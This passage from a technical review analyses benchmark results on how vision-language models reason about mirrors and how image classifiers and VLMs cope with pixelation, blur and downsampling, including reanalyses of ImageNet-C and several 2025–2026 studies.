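| What the mirror adds to the direct view | 25.0 | 49.8 | 48.2 | 67.7 | 90.8 / 92.1 |
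| Whether an object is within reach | 33.3 | 56.0 | 64.3 | 66.9 | 92.2 / 94.4 |
| Choosing the next movement | 16.7 | 9.8 | 9.7 | 39.6 | 91.5 / 94.9 |
| Whether a movement risks a collision | 33.3 | 38.3 | 54.3 | 60.0 | 90.2 / 91.5 |
| All questions | 14.1 | 30.4 | 32.3 | 40.1 | 85.0 / 90.7 |

The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, is also the newest, with a model card from September 2026. It scored 40.1%, nine points more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It improved most at choosing a movement (39.6% against 12.3%), but more than half of the overall gain came from the two perception tasks, which make up 57% of the questions. It was slightly worse than its predecessor at working out the real position of a reflected object (16.8% against 19.1%).

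The position task is hard because the correct rule depends on how the mirror hangs. If a camera faces a wall mirror 4 metres away, with a lamp 1 metre in front of the mirror and a chair 2 metres in front of it, the lamp's reflection appears 5 metres from the camera and the chair's 6. The lamp therefore looks nearer, although the chair is actually 2 metres from the camera and the lamp 3. This mirror reverses only front and back, whereas a mirror on a side wall reverses only left and right. A model that treats either mirror as a window will get one of the three directions wrong and score zero on that question, because all three must be correct. Scores near zero on this task therefore don't mean that the models were wrong about every direction.

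The models show a similar pattern when choosing the next movement. Nine of the ten scored below the 16.7% that guessing would give, so they must favour wrong answers systematically. They may be sending the camera forward, towards the reflection, when it should turn around. Yin and colleagues don't report which wrong answers the models chose, so this is a guess.

### Three correct answers at once

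The visibility task (first row of the table) is scored unusually strictly. Each object comes with three yes-or-no questions: whether it is visible only in a reflection, only directly, or in both ways. A model gets credit only if it answers all three correctly, so random guessing would score about 12.5% (½ × ½ × ½). If a model's three answers are independent, Gemini 3.8 Flash's 37.4% corresponds to 72% correct on single questions.

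That 72% is only five points above what a model would score on single questions by always answering "no", since the right answer is "yes" to exactly one of the three. A guesser who picked one of the three cases at random and answered all three questions consistently would get full credit a third of the time, more often than GPT-5.4 did. This comparison supports Yin and colleagues, who attribute the low scores to a lack of consistency.

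Consistent guesses would also raise the chance level for the whole test from 14.1% to about 22%, since the published averages imply that this task makes up about 40% of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash is still clearly above 22%, but four of the six open models, which scored between 17.2% and 22.9%, are not.

Other scores depend on the question format as well. In the collision and reach tasks, the options are "yes", "no" and "not sure". If "not sure" is rarely the right answer, guessing between "yes" and "no" will score about 50%, not 33.3%. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, the weakest of the ten models overall, had the highest score in the counting task, 31.0%. It is unlikely to be the best at reasoning about mirrors, so it may have scored well by repeating a common number.

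The human scores are less affected, because they are near 80% or above on every task. They come from annotators who answered part of the test. Yin and colleagues don't say whether these annotators were the ones who had trained for eight hours on the same types of question. If they were, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. People were poor at noticing a misplaced reflection in the experiments by Nightingale and colleagues, but that task required much finer geometric judgments than "left or right" and "in front or behind".

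### Marked mirrors and misleading depth

In the main test, every model received the photograph and the depth map with the mirror regions already marked on both. The low scores therefore can't come simply from failing to find the mirror. To measure what each addition contributed, Yin and colleagues ran one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on four versions of the input:

| Input | All questions | Within reach | Collision risk |
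|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph alone | 30.3 | 57.2 | 52.6 |
| With mirror regions marked | 31.3 | 62.1 | 45.7 |
| With depth map | 29.6 | 61.4 | 36.0 |
| With both | 30.4 | 56.0 | 38.3 |

Marking the mirrors raised the overall score by one point. Scores rose from 39.8% to 42.7% for matching objects with their reflections and by about five points for judging what is within reach. The score for finding the real positions of reflected objects stayed between 2 and 3% whatever the input. This fits the distinction between locating a mirror and interpreting what it shows, but the model may also have made little use of the marking. Qwen3.5-9B seems to handle masks poorly, since it scored 33.0% with drawn boxes and only 27.9% with masks in a separate comparison of ways to point out an object.

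The depth map lowered the collision score by almost 17 points. Yin and colleagues attribute the drop to how a depth camera measures mirrors. Suppose a mirror 2 metres in front of the camera reflects a chair 3 metres behind the camera. Light travels 5 metres from the chair to the mirror and 2 metres back to the camera, so the camera reports a distance of 7 metres. The depth map then shows 7 metres of free space ahead, although the mirror blocks the way after 2. A model that relies on the map will judge it safe to move forward.

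This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The task probably has 175 questions, since all the collision scores in the paper correspond to whole numbers out of 175. If so, Qwen3.5-9B fell from 92 correct answers to 63, which is unlikely to be luck. However, marking the mirrors without any depth map also lowered the score, to 80, although a marked region contains no false distances. Some of the drop may therefore come from adding anything to the picture. The paper also reports only the share of correct answers, so the model may have lost points by answering "not sure" more often rather than by misjudging distances.

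Depth did not lower scores on the other decision tasks. The score for whether an object is within reach rose by four points, and the average for all three decision tasks rose from 29.8% to 30.2%. Yin and colleagues also tested SpatialRGPT, a model built to use depth maps, on a subset of the questions. Depth raised its score from 37.5% to 39.3%. On the same questions, GPT-5.4 gained half a point and Qwen3.5-9B lost a point and a half.

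People gained more from the depth maps, almost six points overall, perhaps because they know when to distrust them. But the annotators who set the correct answers had consulted the same maps, so people who saw the maps were also more likely to agree with the annotators.

### How much of the failure is due to the mirrors

A low score in a room with a mirror doesn't by itself show that the mirror caused it, because VLMs make spatial errors in ordinary rooms too. Yin and colleagues ran a control on 10,000 questions about scenes without reflections. Four models answered them with and without depth maps:

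| Model | Photograph alone | With depth map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.0 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.2 | 65.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 57.3 | 57.0 |

In the control scenes, which had no mirrors, adding depth changed every score by less than one point. Yin and colleagues conclude that an additional input does not by itself explain the 17-point drop in the collision task. But the control included spatial-relation questions and no collision questions. Across all questions, depth lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score by 0.7 points in the mirror scenes and 0.6 points in the scenes without mirrors. The evidence that depth is especially harmful in mirror scenes therefore comes from one task and one model.

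The gap between the 57 to 66% here and the 3 to 18% that the models in the earlier table scored for the positions of reflected objects doesn't show that mirrors have an equally large effect, because MIRA-Bench requires three directions to be right at once, with a chance level of 3.7%. If GPT-5.4's errors in the three directions are independent, its 17.7% corresponds to 56% correct for each direction, not far below its score in the control. The questions and pictures also differ, so the control can't show how much of the overall failure is specific to reflection.

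A better comparison would use the same photographs and the same three-direction question, but for two directly visible objects. The position task includes no such question, since at least one object is always in the mirror. Covering the mirror with a poster and repeating the questions about reach and collision would also help.

Some evidence suggests that errors in perception and position lead to wrong decisions. When GPT-5.4 answered the linked perception and position questions about an object correctly, it failed 45% of the decisions about that object. When it got at least one of them wrong, it failed 64%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 57% and 66%. The link may not be causal, because objects that are small or partly hidden would make all the questions harder.

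### Agents that look for themselves in a mirror

A mirror can also show a camera what it can't otherwise see, such as the body carrying it. Psychologists have used mirrors this way to test animals since 1970. Chimpanzees can use a mirror to examine their own bodies, though researchers disagree about whether this requires self-awareness. Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) built a similar test for VLMs in *MIRROR on the Wall*. They make no claim about self-awareness and test only whether a model can learn something about its own body from a reflection and act on it.

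The model controls a humanoid robot in a simulated room. It sees the room through the robot's eyes but never sees the robot's body directly. The room contains a mirror and three coloured cubes, one of which matches the robot. At each step the model receives the current picture and a short text about what came before, then moves forward or back, turns by 30 degrees, or ends the run. It succeeds if it ends the run next to the matching cube within 100 steps.

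A correct choice could be a lucky guess, so Ziliotto and colleagues added four variations:

- **No mirror:** the colour can't be known, so any success must come from guessing or an unintended clue.
- **False statement:** the instructions open by telling the model that it is a robot of the wrong colour.
- **Other robots:** one to six other robots move around the room and also appear in the mirror.
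- **Clutter:** other robots and objects partly block the reflection. There is no cube to choose, and the model has to state its colour when it ends the run.

They also recorded whether the mirror came into view before the model decided, and what colour the model claimed to be at each step. They ran each of eight models 21 times per condition. The table gives the number of successes; guessing among the three cubes would average seven.

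| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False statement | Other robots | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 8 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 |

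With the mirror, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus did far better than guessing would explain. The two Gemma models each had twelve successes, which would happen by luck about once in 50 tests. Every model did better with the mirror than without it, although Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only one success. Some of the difference arises because models without a mirror often ran out of time while still exploring, which counts as a failure.

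Claude's 11 successes in 21 runs without a mirror could be due to chance rather than a shortcut. Guessing would produce 11 or more about once in 18 tests, so one such result among eight models is not surprising. Claude claimed a colour in all 21 runs, although it had no evidence for one. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they require an entry for the robot's identity at every step and don't include "unknown" as an option.

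The models rarely failed because they couldn't find the mirror. Gemma 4 26B had it in view in every run but chose the right cube in only 12. Ministral had it in view in 18 runs but succeeded in only two, largely because it ended only three runs before the limit. In the others it never chose a cube, although it had named the right colour at some point in 14 of the 21 runs.

The instructions make the basic task easier. They tell the model to identify its own body colour "using mirror evidence", so it doesn't have to work out that a mirror is relevant. With no other robot in the room, it only needs to find the robot in the mirror and report its colour. Reflection doesn't change colour, so the model needs none of the geometry that makes MIRA-Bench difficult.

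Claude fell from 19 successes to 3 after the false statement, the largest drop in the experiment. The mirror was in view in every run, but Claude named the right colour in only six of them. The false colour was in the system prompt, which models are trained to treat as authoritative. A model that accepts it has a reason to think the mirror shows a different robot. The result shows that text can override what a model sees, but it doesn't show that Claude misread the reflection. GPT-5.1 was unaffected, with 11 successes in both conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the right colour at some point in 20 of the 21 runs but went to the right cube in only seven.

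The instructions for the cluttered room were "Explore the room and observe distractor robots", with no request for the model to state its own colour. Most failures there were runs that ended without a stated colour, which is a reasonable response to those instructions. Ziliotto and colleagues instead interpret the low scores as a failure to cope with a partly hidden reflection.

The condition with other robots better tests whether a model can tell which reflection is its own. Three models succeeded in 14 or 15 of 21 runs, well above chance. They could have done this by checking which reflection moved when they did, as the researchers intended, but each model sees only one picture at a time, which makes movements hard to compare. They could also have used a simpler cue that is visible in a single picture. A robot squarely facing a flat mirror always sees its own reflection in the centre, looking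 straight back. Ziliotto and colleagues didn't test which cue the models used.

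## Pixelated photographs in image classifiers

Researchers can pixelate any photograph to an exact strength with a few lines of code, whereas shadows and reflections need careful staging or editing. Much of the evidence comes from one standard test, ImageNet-C, which applies pixelation and 14 other corruptions to ImageNet photographs. Pixelation more than doubled the error rates of several well-known networks from the 2010s. Newer networks seem to make fewer errors on pixelated photographs, partly because their training data probably include some. Training a network to rely on outlines is a common suggestion, but it can make the network less accurate on severely pixelated photographs.

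### How ImageNet-C measures pixelation

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C to measure how well classifiers handle everyday image damage that was absent from their training. Pixelation, in their description, occurs when someone enlarges a low-resolution image, and their program imitates this. An adapted copy of the program in yamle, an open-source code library, shrinks the picture by block averaging and enlarges it again. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the five severities work out as follows:

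| Severity | Scale | Width after shrinking | Width of a block | Share of values kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 134 | 1 or 2 pixels | 36% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 112 | 2 pixels | 25% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 89 | 2 or 3 pixels | 16% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 67 | 3 or 4 pixels | 9% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 56 | 4 pixels | 6% |

Some corruptions do more damage than others, so raw error rates are hard to compare across the 15 types. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, the network from 2012. If E₁ to E₅ are a network's error rates at the five severities, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's, then

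corruption error = 100 × (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

AlexNet mislabelled 71.8% of the pixelated pictures on average. ResNet-50 had a corruption error of 77 for pixelation, meaning its average error rate was 77% of AlexNet's, or 55.3%.

A network can get a good corruption error by being more accurate on all pictures. To isolate the effect of corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich first subtract each network's error rate on clean photographs. Pixelation raised ResNet-50's error rate from 23.9% to 55.3%, or 31.4 percentage points, and AlexNet's from 43.5% to 71.8%, or 28.3 points. The relative corruption error for ResNet-50 is 100 × 31.4/28.3 = 111. ResNet-50 classified more pixelated pictures correctly than AlexNet, but pixelation raised its error rate by more.

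The next table gives the pixelation results for all seven networks in the main comparison. The average error rates are calculated from the published scores, as for ResNet-50.

| Network | Clean error (%) | Corruption error | Pixelated error (%) | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 | 71.8 | 100 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 109 | 78.3 | 129 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 107 | 76.8 | 161 |
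| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 102 | 73.2 | 161 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 85 | 61.0 | 125 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 80 | 57.4 | 97 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 77 | 55.3 | 111 |

The two plain VGG networks, from 2014, made far fewer errors than AlexNet on clean photographs but more on pixelated ones. Pixelation was the only one of the 15 corruptions on which they did worse than AlexNet. Batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network to a common range, helped VGG-19 more with pixelation than with any other corruption.

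Averaged over all 15 corruptions, the relative score hardly changed between AlexNet and ResNet-50. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that years of progress had made networks more accurate but barely more robust. Larger networks did better. ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, lowered the average corruption error from 76.7 to 62.2 and the relative score from 105.0 to 80.1. Hendrycks and Dietterich state that pixelation doesn't confuse people, but their paper includes no human experiment.

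### Newer classifiers

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) provides the most direct later comparison. It reports accuracies on pixelated pictures of 26.5% for AlexNet and 49.7% for a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled images. AlexNet's score is close to its 28.2% in 2019, so the two tests seem comparable. The DINO network beats the older ResNet-50 by only about five points. Even that gap may overstate the improvement, because the study uses the DINO network as an upper limit for other training methods, so it may have been trained on some corrupted pictures.

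*Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, a model from OpenAI that matches images with captions, had an accuracy of 33.0% on pixelated pictures, against an average of 25.7% over all 15 corruptions. The test probably used only the highest severity, with the coarsest blocks, so CLIP's lower pixelation score isn't comparable with averages that include milder severities. That would explain why CLIP scored only 13.0% on pictures with Gaussian noise, barely more than AlexNet's average of 11.4% over the five severities. TDA, a method that adapts CLIP to the test pictures as they come in, raised the pixelation score to 38.8%.

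CLIP looks more robust to pixelation in an easier test. *SwordBench* (2026) measured how corruptions affect CLIP's accuracy on two individual concepts and found consistent drops only for Gaussian noise and shot noise. Two concepts are very few, but the difference makes sense because choosing among 1,000 labels, including more than a hundred dog breeds, often depends on small details, while detecting one broad concept may not.

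Indirect evidence also suggests that newer networks tolerate low resolution fairly well. *Align & Invert* (2025) reduced the resolution of 100 ImageNet pictures and found that DINOv2, a widely used vision encoder, still produced patch vectors similar to those of the originals. Similar vectors don't guarantee the right label, but in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), classifiers lost less accuracy to the perturbations that changed the encoder's output less.

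Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that good scores on ImageNet-C no longer show that a network can handle unfamiliar distortions. Many recent networks train on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, including blurred, noisy and heavily compressed ones. The researchers searched LAION, one such collection, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found similar pictures. Using a standard measure of the distance between image collections, they also found that LAION was about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from their own test, which uses six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web.

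One of the six, Mosaic, resembles pixelation but replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar colour, so every tile contains misleading detail instead of none. The models that Li and colleagues tested had average accuracy near or above 60% on ImageNet-C, but their scores on the new distortions were much lower and varied more. Some of the progress on pixelation since 2019 may therefore reflect exposure to pixelated pictures rather than a general ability to cope with missing detail.

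### Comparisons with people

In the best-known comparison of people and networks on degraded pictures, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, collected 82,880 human answers under twelve kinds of degradation. Block pixelation was not among them. The twelve were:

- removing the colours or replacing them with false ones;
- lowering the contrast or adding random noise;
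- removing fine detail (blur) or removing everything except fine detail;
- rotating the picture;
- two changes to the wave patterns that make up a picture, called phase noise and power equalisation;
- three versions of a distortion called eidolon, which scrambles the picture to a chosen degree.

Blur is the closest to pixelation, because both remove fine detail, but blur adds no block edges.

Each person saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern for another 200, then clicked on one of 16 categories such as dog, car or chair. The researchers kept the display short to limit people to a quick first impression, since the networks also process a picture in a single pass. Five or six people took part in most of the experiments. The researchers gave the same task to GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, three networks trained on ordinary photographs.

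People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did better on the other ten degradations, by a clear margin for blur, noise, rotation and the eidolons. As the pictures got worse, the networks increasingly favoured a few categories, while people kept using all 16 about equally.

The researchers then trained networks on the degraded pictures. These networks consistently beat people on the exact distortion they had trained on, but did very poorly on others. Salt-and-pepper noise (random pixels turned black or white) looks much like uniform noise (every pixel changed by a random amount) to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise fell to chance level on uniform noise.

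People's advantage has since shrunk. Li and colleagues showed their new distortions to 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture, and collected 11,400 answers. The best networks matched or outperformed the best people. The study tested six artificial distortions rather than ordinary pixelation, but it shows that it is no longer safe to assume people have the general lead they held in 2018.

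### Missing texture, false edges and aliasing

Pixelation could cause a network to misclassify a photograph in at least three ways, which may well act together. The simplest is that it removes fine texture, such as fur, feathers or wood grain, which many convolutional networks rely on heavily. If this is the main problem, a network trained to rely less on fine texture should make fewer errors on pixelated photographs.

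Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, tried this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. They changed the first three layers of the network so that each one processes both its normal input and a blurred copy. An extra term in the training penalty discourages differences between the two outputs:

total penalty = label error + 0.2 × difference between the two outputs

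Accuracy on pixelated pictures rose from 81.58% to 82.44%, while accuracy on clean ones fell from 84.82% to 84.23%, so the gap shrank from 3.2 points to 1.8. Average accuracy rose by 1.9 points on blurred pictures and fell by 1.9 points on noisy ones. The pattern fits the texture explanation, but the gain on pixelated pictures is less than one point, and retraining the same network from different starting weights can shift accuracy by a few tenths of a point.

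The test was also mild, because the ImageNet-C program uses scales of 0.95 to 0.65 for pictures as small as those in CIFAR-10. Even the highest severity keeps 39% of the pixel values, slightly more than the lowest severity on ImageNet. Ranabhat and colleagues hoped to make the network rely more on shape, but they left measuring this for future work.

Both plain VGG networks did better than AlexNet on all four types of blur in ImageNet-C but worse on pixelation. Blur also removes fine detail, so missing texture alone doesn't easily explain these results. Unlike blur, pixelation adds false edges along the block borders. VGG's filters are 3 by 3 pixels, while those in AlexNet's first layer are 11 by 11. On a grid of 4-pixel blocks, a 3 by 3 filter fits entirely inside one block at 4 of every 16 positions, where it detects no change, and crosses at least one false border at the other 12. An 11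 by 11 filter always covers several blocks, so it can average out some of the borders. But VGG-19 with batch normalisation has the same small filters and did much better, so filter size can't be the whole explanation.

Pixelation removes detail and adds false edges at the block borders. Enlarging the shrunken picture smoothly, instead of repeating its values, would separate these effects, because the result contains the same information but has no block borders. If a network then recovered most of its accuracy, the false edges must have caused most of the loss; otherwise, the missing detail must have. Hendrycks and Dietterich's test includes only the version with blocks.

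Aliasing inside the network is a third possibility. Most convolutional networks shrink their maps several times, often by computing or keeping only every second value. Suppose a filter marks the block borders along one row of a picture, at positions 0, 4, 8 and 12. Keeping only the even positions preserves every mark. Keeping every second value again leaves a row of only marks, as if there were an edge everywhere. If the picture moves by one pixel, the marks are at 1, 5, 9 and 13, and the first reduction removes them all. Real filters respond over a wider area, so the effect would be less extreme.

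Networks are sensitive to small shifts even on clean photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich slid pictures sideways one pixel at a time and counted how often the top label changed with each step. Going by their published scores, the rate was about 11% for AlexNet and 5% for ResNet-50. When they resized the pictures in small steps instead, ResNet-18 changed its label 15.6% of the time. Aliasing has the weakest evidence of the three mechanisms. These results fit it, but other causes are possible, and the experiment used no pixelated pictures. Researchers could test this explanation by adding a slight blur before each reduction inside a network and checking whether its accuracy on pixelated pictures improves.

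### A network trained to rely on edges

If fine texture is fragile, it seems sensible to make networks use shape instead, as people mostly do. Hendrycks and Dietterich found some support for this when they tested a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary photographs and copies repainted in the style of other pictures, which makes texture a poor guide to the label. Its average corruption error was 69.3, compared with 76.7 for one trained only on the ordinary photographs.

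An average can hide failures on particular corruptions, however. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, trained a network to rely on edges and found that its advantage on pixelated pictures reversed as the blocks got larger. They used data from an event camera, whose pixels report only changes in brightness. Such a camera records little from a plain wall but responds strongly to the outlines of things that move across its view. The training went as follows:

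1. A teacher network learned to label event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs shown on a monitor.
2. A student network, a ResNet-34, received the original colour photographs.
3. Its training penalty combined the usual label error with a term for disagreement with the teacher's probabilities, so it learned partly from a network that had access only to changes in brightness.

The table compares the student with an ordinary ResNet-34. In the last row, each picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, and the score is the share of decisions that follow the shape. People score about 96% on this test.

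| Test (%) | Ordinary network | Edge-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean photographs | 73.9 | 69.7 |
| Accuracy on greyscale photographs | 62.4 | 64.6 |
| Accuracy on line drawings of edges | 10.8 | 13.3 |
| Accuracy on silhouettes | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Decisions that follow shape | 21.2 | 37.5 |

Kihara and colleagues compared the networks by retention, which is accuracy on damaged pictures divided by accuracy on clean ones. The edge-trained network retained more of its accuracy than the ordinary one under mild pixelation, but less under severe pixelation. Its lower accuracy on clean photographs can't explain its lower retention under severe pixelation, because retention is relative to each network's own clean accuracy. The researchers show the reversal in graphs, without exact figures.

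The proposed explanation is that larger blocks break up an object's main contours, which small blocks leave intact. A smooth slanted edge becomes a staircase with steps four pixels high, and a thin part such as a bird's leg can blend into its background. The ordinary network can still use colour and any remaining coarse texture.

The same study also tested JPEG compression and blur. Heavy JPEG compression, like pixelation, produces visible block borders, because the format processes a picture in squares of 8 by 8 pixels. Yet the edge-trained network retained more accuracy than the ordinary one even under strong compression. Blur adds no borders but weakens real edges, and under strong blur the edge-trained network could be less accurate than the ordinary one. Damage to real outlines therefore seems to harm this network's accuracy more than false edges do. This inference is loose, because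 the corruptions differ in strength and JPEG keeps some detail inside each square.

Training a network to rely on outlines instead of texture protects it under mild pixelation, which removes texture first, but leaves it vulnerable when the outlines break up too. This counts against the simple advice to make networks rely on shape. A network that could use whichever cue survived would be safer than one trained to prefer outlines.

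"Shape" also covers several different cues. Among the networks that Kihara and colleagues compared, one trained on adversarial examples followed shape most often, in 57.2% of decisions, but it scored only 4.4% on the line drawings, less than half the ordinary network's score. The network trained on repainted pictures followed shape 42.8% of the time. On photographs cut into squares and shuffled, which breaks up large shapes, it did about as well as the ordinary network, while the edge-trained one lost accuracy more sharply. A network that scores higher for following shape may therefore rely on thin contours, broad outlines or something else, and pixelation affects these differently.

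Kihara and colleagues tested pixelation only on ResNet-34 networks, not on transformers. The teacher was also weak, at 48.4% accuracy on its own recordings, so some of the student's poor performance on damaged pictures may come from the teacher's mistakes rather than from a reliance on edges.

### What training on pixelated pictures can repair

Training a network on pixelated pictures would probably restore much of the accuracy it loses to pixelation. Geirhos and colleagues' 2018 study didn't test this directly, but its networks adapted well to every distortion they trained on. A network that trains on blocky pictures can learn to match coarse patterns of colour to labels and to ignore the block borders. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage such training for networks that will be evaluated on their test, because the results would overstate how robust the networks are to unfamiliar distortions.

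The 2018 results also suggest that training on pixelated images wouldn't help much with other distortions. A network trained only on pixelated images could still fail on noise or fog, and perhaps on pixelation with much larger blocks than those in its training images.

Training on more varied alterations can make classifiers more robust to a wide range of corruptions, even those left out of training. In *VITA*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2022) trained networks on three kinds of altered picture: those slightly rotated, shifted or rescaled, those with small adversarial changes, and those in which a generative model combined such alterations. The training included none of the 15 corruptions used in the test. For ResNeXt, the average error rate on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 27.5% to 8.9%. Ordinary adversarial training lowered it only to 27.0%, so the variety of the alterations seems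 to have mattered. These figures are averages over all 15 corruptions, and the pixelation among them is the mild version for small pictures, so they don't show how well the method would work on large blocks.

Training cannot restore detail that averaging has removed. If two breeds of dog differ only in a coat pattern that pixelation erases, the best a network can do is guess the breed that is more common in such pictures.

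## Small details and resized images in vision-language models

VLMs usually work on a shrunken copy of a picture, because processing more pixels takes more computation. If shrinking the picture turns a number plate into a grey smudge, no model can read the plate from that copy. But VLMs also miss details that survive the shrinking. A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the detail was lost or the model failed to use it, so researchers have to control how much detail the model receives.

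### Pixelation, blur and enlargement

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied the idea of ImageNet-C to VLMs, testing 11 open models on 133 corrupted settings. These were made up of 42 corruptions at three severities each, plus seven simple changes such as turning the picture upside down. The main results are averages over nine models that answer directly, without writing out their reasoning. On 869 questions from MMBench, a multiple-choice test about pictures, these models got 85 to 91% right. They still got about 41% right without any picture.

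The table shows how many percentage points two families of models lost on MMBench.

| Corruption | Qwen, mild | Qwen, medium | Qwen, severe | InternVL, mild | InternVL, medium | InternVL, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

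How bad a picture looks to a person is a poor guide to these losses. Cutting the brightness to a tenth makes a photograph nearly black but lowered the nine models' average by only 1.6 points. Mild glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels and blurs the result, lowered it by 8.1. (The appendix gives the three Qwen models a loss of 4.0 points from the same darkening. But it also shows that only about 3% of their answers turned from right to wrong, and a score can't fall by more than that, so one of these figures must be wrong.)

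Glass blur did less damage at the higher severities. Of the settings listed in the appendix, only the blur strength changes between them. If the pixel shuffling stays the same, a stronger blur would smooth out the scrambled pixels, which could explain why the damage decreased.

Upsampling caused the largest losses, reaching 33.9 points for the worst-hit model. The appendix describes this corruption only as enlargement by interpolation, by a factor of 1.5, 3 or 6, and doesn't state whether the program then crops the picture to its original size. This matters because a crop would leave 44% of the scene at the mildest setting, 11% at the middle one and 3% at the strongest.

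The upsampling corruption probably removes part of the scene, in which case the 34-point loss is weak evidence of how sensitive models are to resampling itself. Gemma 3 works at a fixed image size, so it would shrink an enlarged picture back to nearly the original, yet it lost 32.1 points at the strongest setting. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) enlarged pictures by factors from 1.5 to 6 without removing anything, and one of the models they tested, Pixtral, still gave 89% of its originally correct answers on average.

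Other results do support the conclusion that VLMs are sensitive to changes in geometry. Turning pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, and severe elastic distortion, which bends the picture like a rubber sheet, lowered each model's score by at least 23 points.

Saxena and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that the cause is how vision transformers divide a picture into patches. In their account, distortion and interpolation give the patches contents unlike those in the training images, while darkening and compression leave the arrangement inside each patch intact. A simpler explanation may be that many MMBench questions depend on layout, so bending or flipping the picture can change the information needed to answer them.

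The tests on classifiers did not settle whether missing detail or false edges do the harm, and the pixelation results help with this question. Severe pixelation reduces the picture to 20% of its width and height, which keeps 4% of the pixel values. Severe downsampling reduces it to 15%, which keeps about 2%.

| Family | Points lost to severe pixelation | Points lost to severe downsampling |
|---|---|---|
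| Qwen | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Molmo | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Gemma | 11.4 | 8.8 |
| InternVL | 13.0 | 9.7 |

Every model family lost more from pixelation than from downsampling, although pixelation kept almost twice as many values. Missing detail can't explain this difference, so the block edges probably caused some of the loss. This inference depends on the downsampling program not producing blocks of its own, which the appendix doesn't specify.

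Two Qwen models lost more points when prompted to reason step by step than when they answered directly. Averaged over all settings, the losses were about 2.5 and 3.2 points with reasoning, and 1.9 and 2.5 without. A later version of *VLM-RobustBench*, for the ICML conference, covers 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and again concludes that visual severity is a weak predictor of difficulty.

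### How far a picture can shrink

Downsampling removes detail without adding blocks or distorting shapes, so it shows more directly how much detail a task needs. In *VisualDeltas*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rendered tables of numbers as images, shrank them in steps and asked two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-VL the same 1,584 questions at each step.

| Width and height (% of original) | Pixels kept (%) | Larger model correct (%) | Smaller model correct (%) |
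|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 67.1 | 59.0 |
| 80 | 64 | 68.0 | 60.7 |
| 60 | 36 | 68.0 | 59.7 |
| 40 | 16 | 66.6 | 55.8 |
| 20 | 4 | 56.5 | 44.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 33.4 | 25.2 |

The larger model's score fell by half a point when images were reduced to 40% of their original width and height, which removed 84% of their pixels. It fell another 10 points between 40% and 20%, and another 23 between 20% and 10%.

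A threshold like this makes sense for text. If the digits in a table are 16 pixels tall, they shrink to 6.4 pixels when the image is resized to 40%, 3.2 at 20% and 1.6 at 10%. A digit remains legible until its strokes start to merge, after which an 8 may look the same as a 3. Text size varies between tables, so they become illegible at different scales, and accuracy across a set of tables falls gradually rather than all at once.

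The threshold depends on the task. When images were reduced to 10% of their original size, the larger model's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 50.6% on questions about ordinary photographs, a much smaller drop than for tables. On MathVision, a set of mathematical problems with simple diagrams, accuracy hardly changed (24.9% to 24.0%), though the model solved only a quarter of the problems at the original size, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

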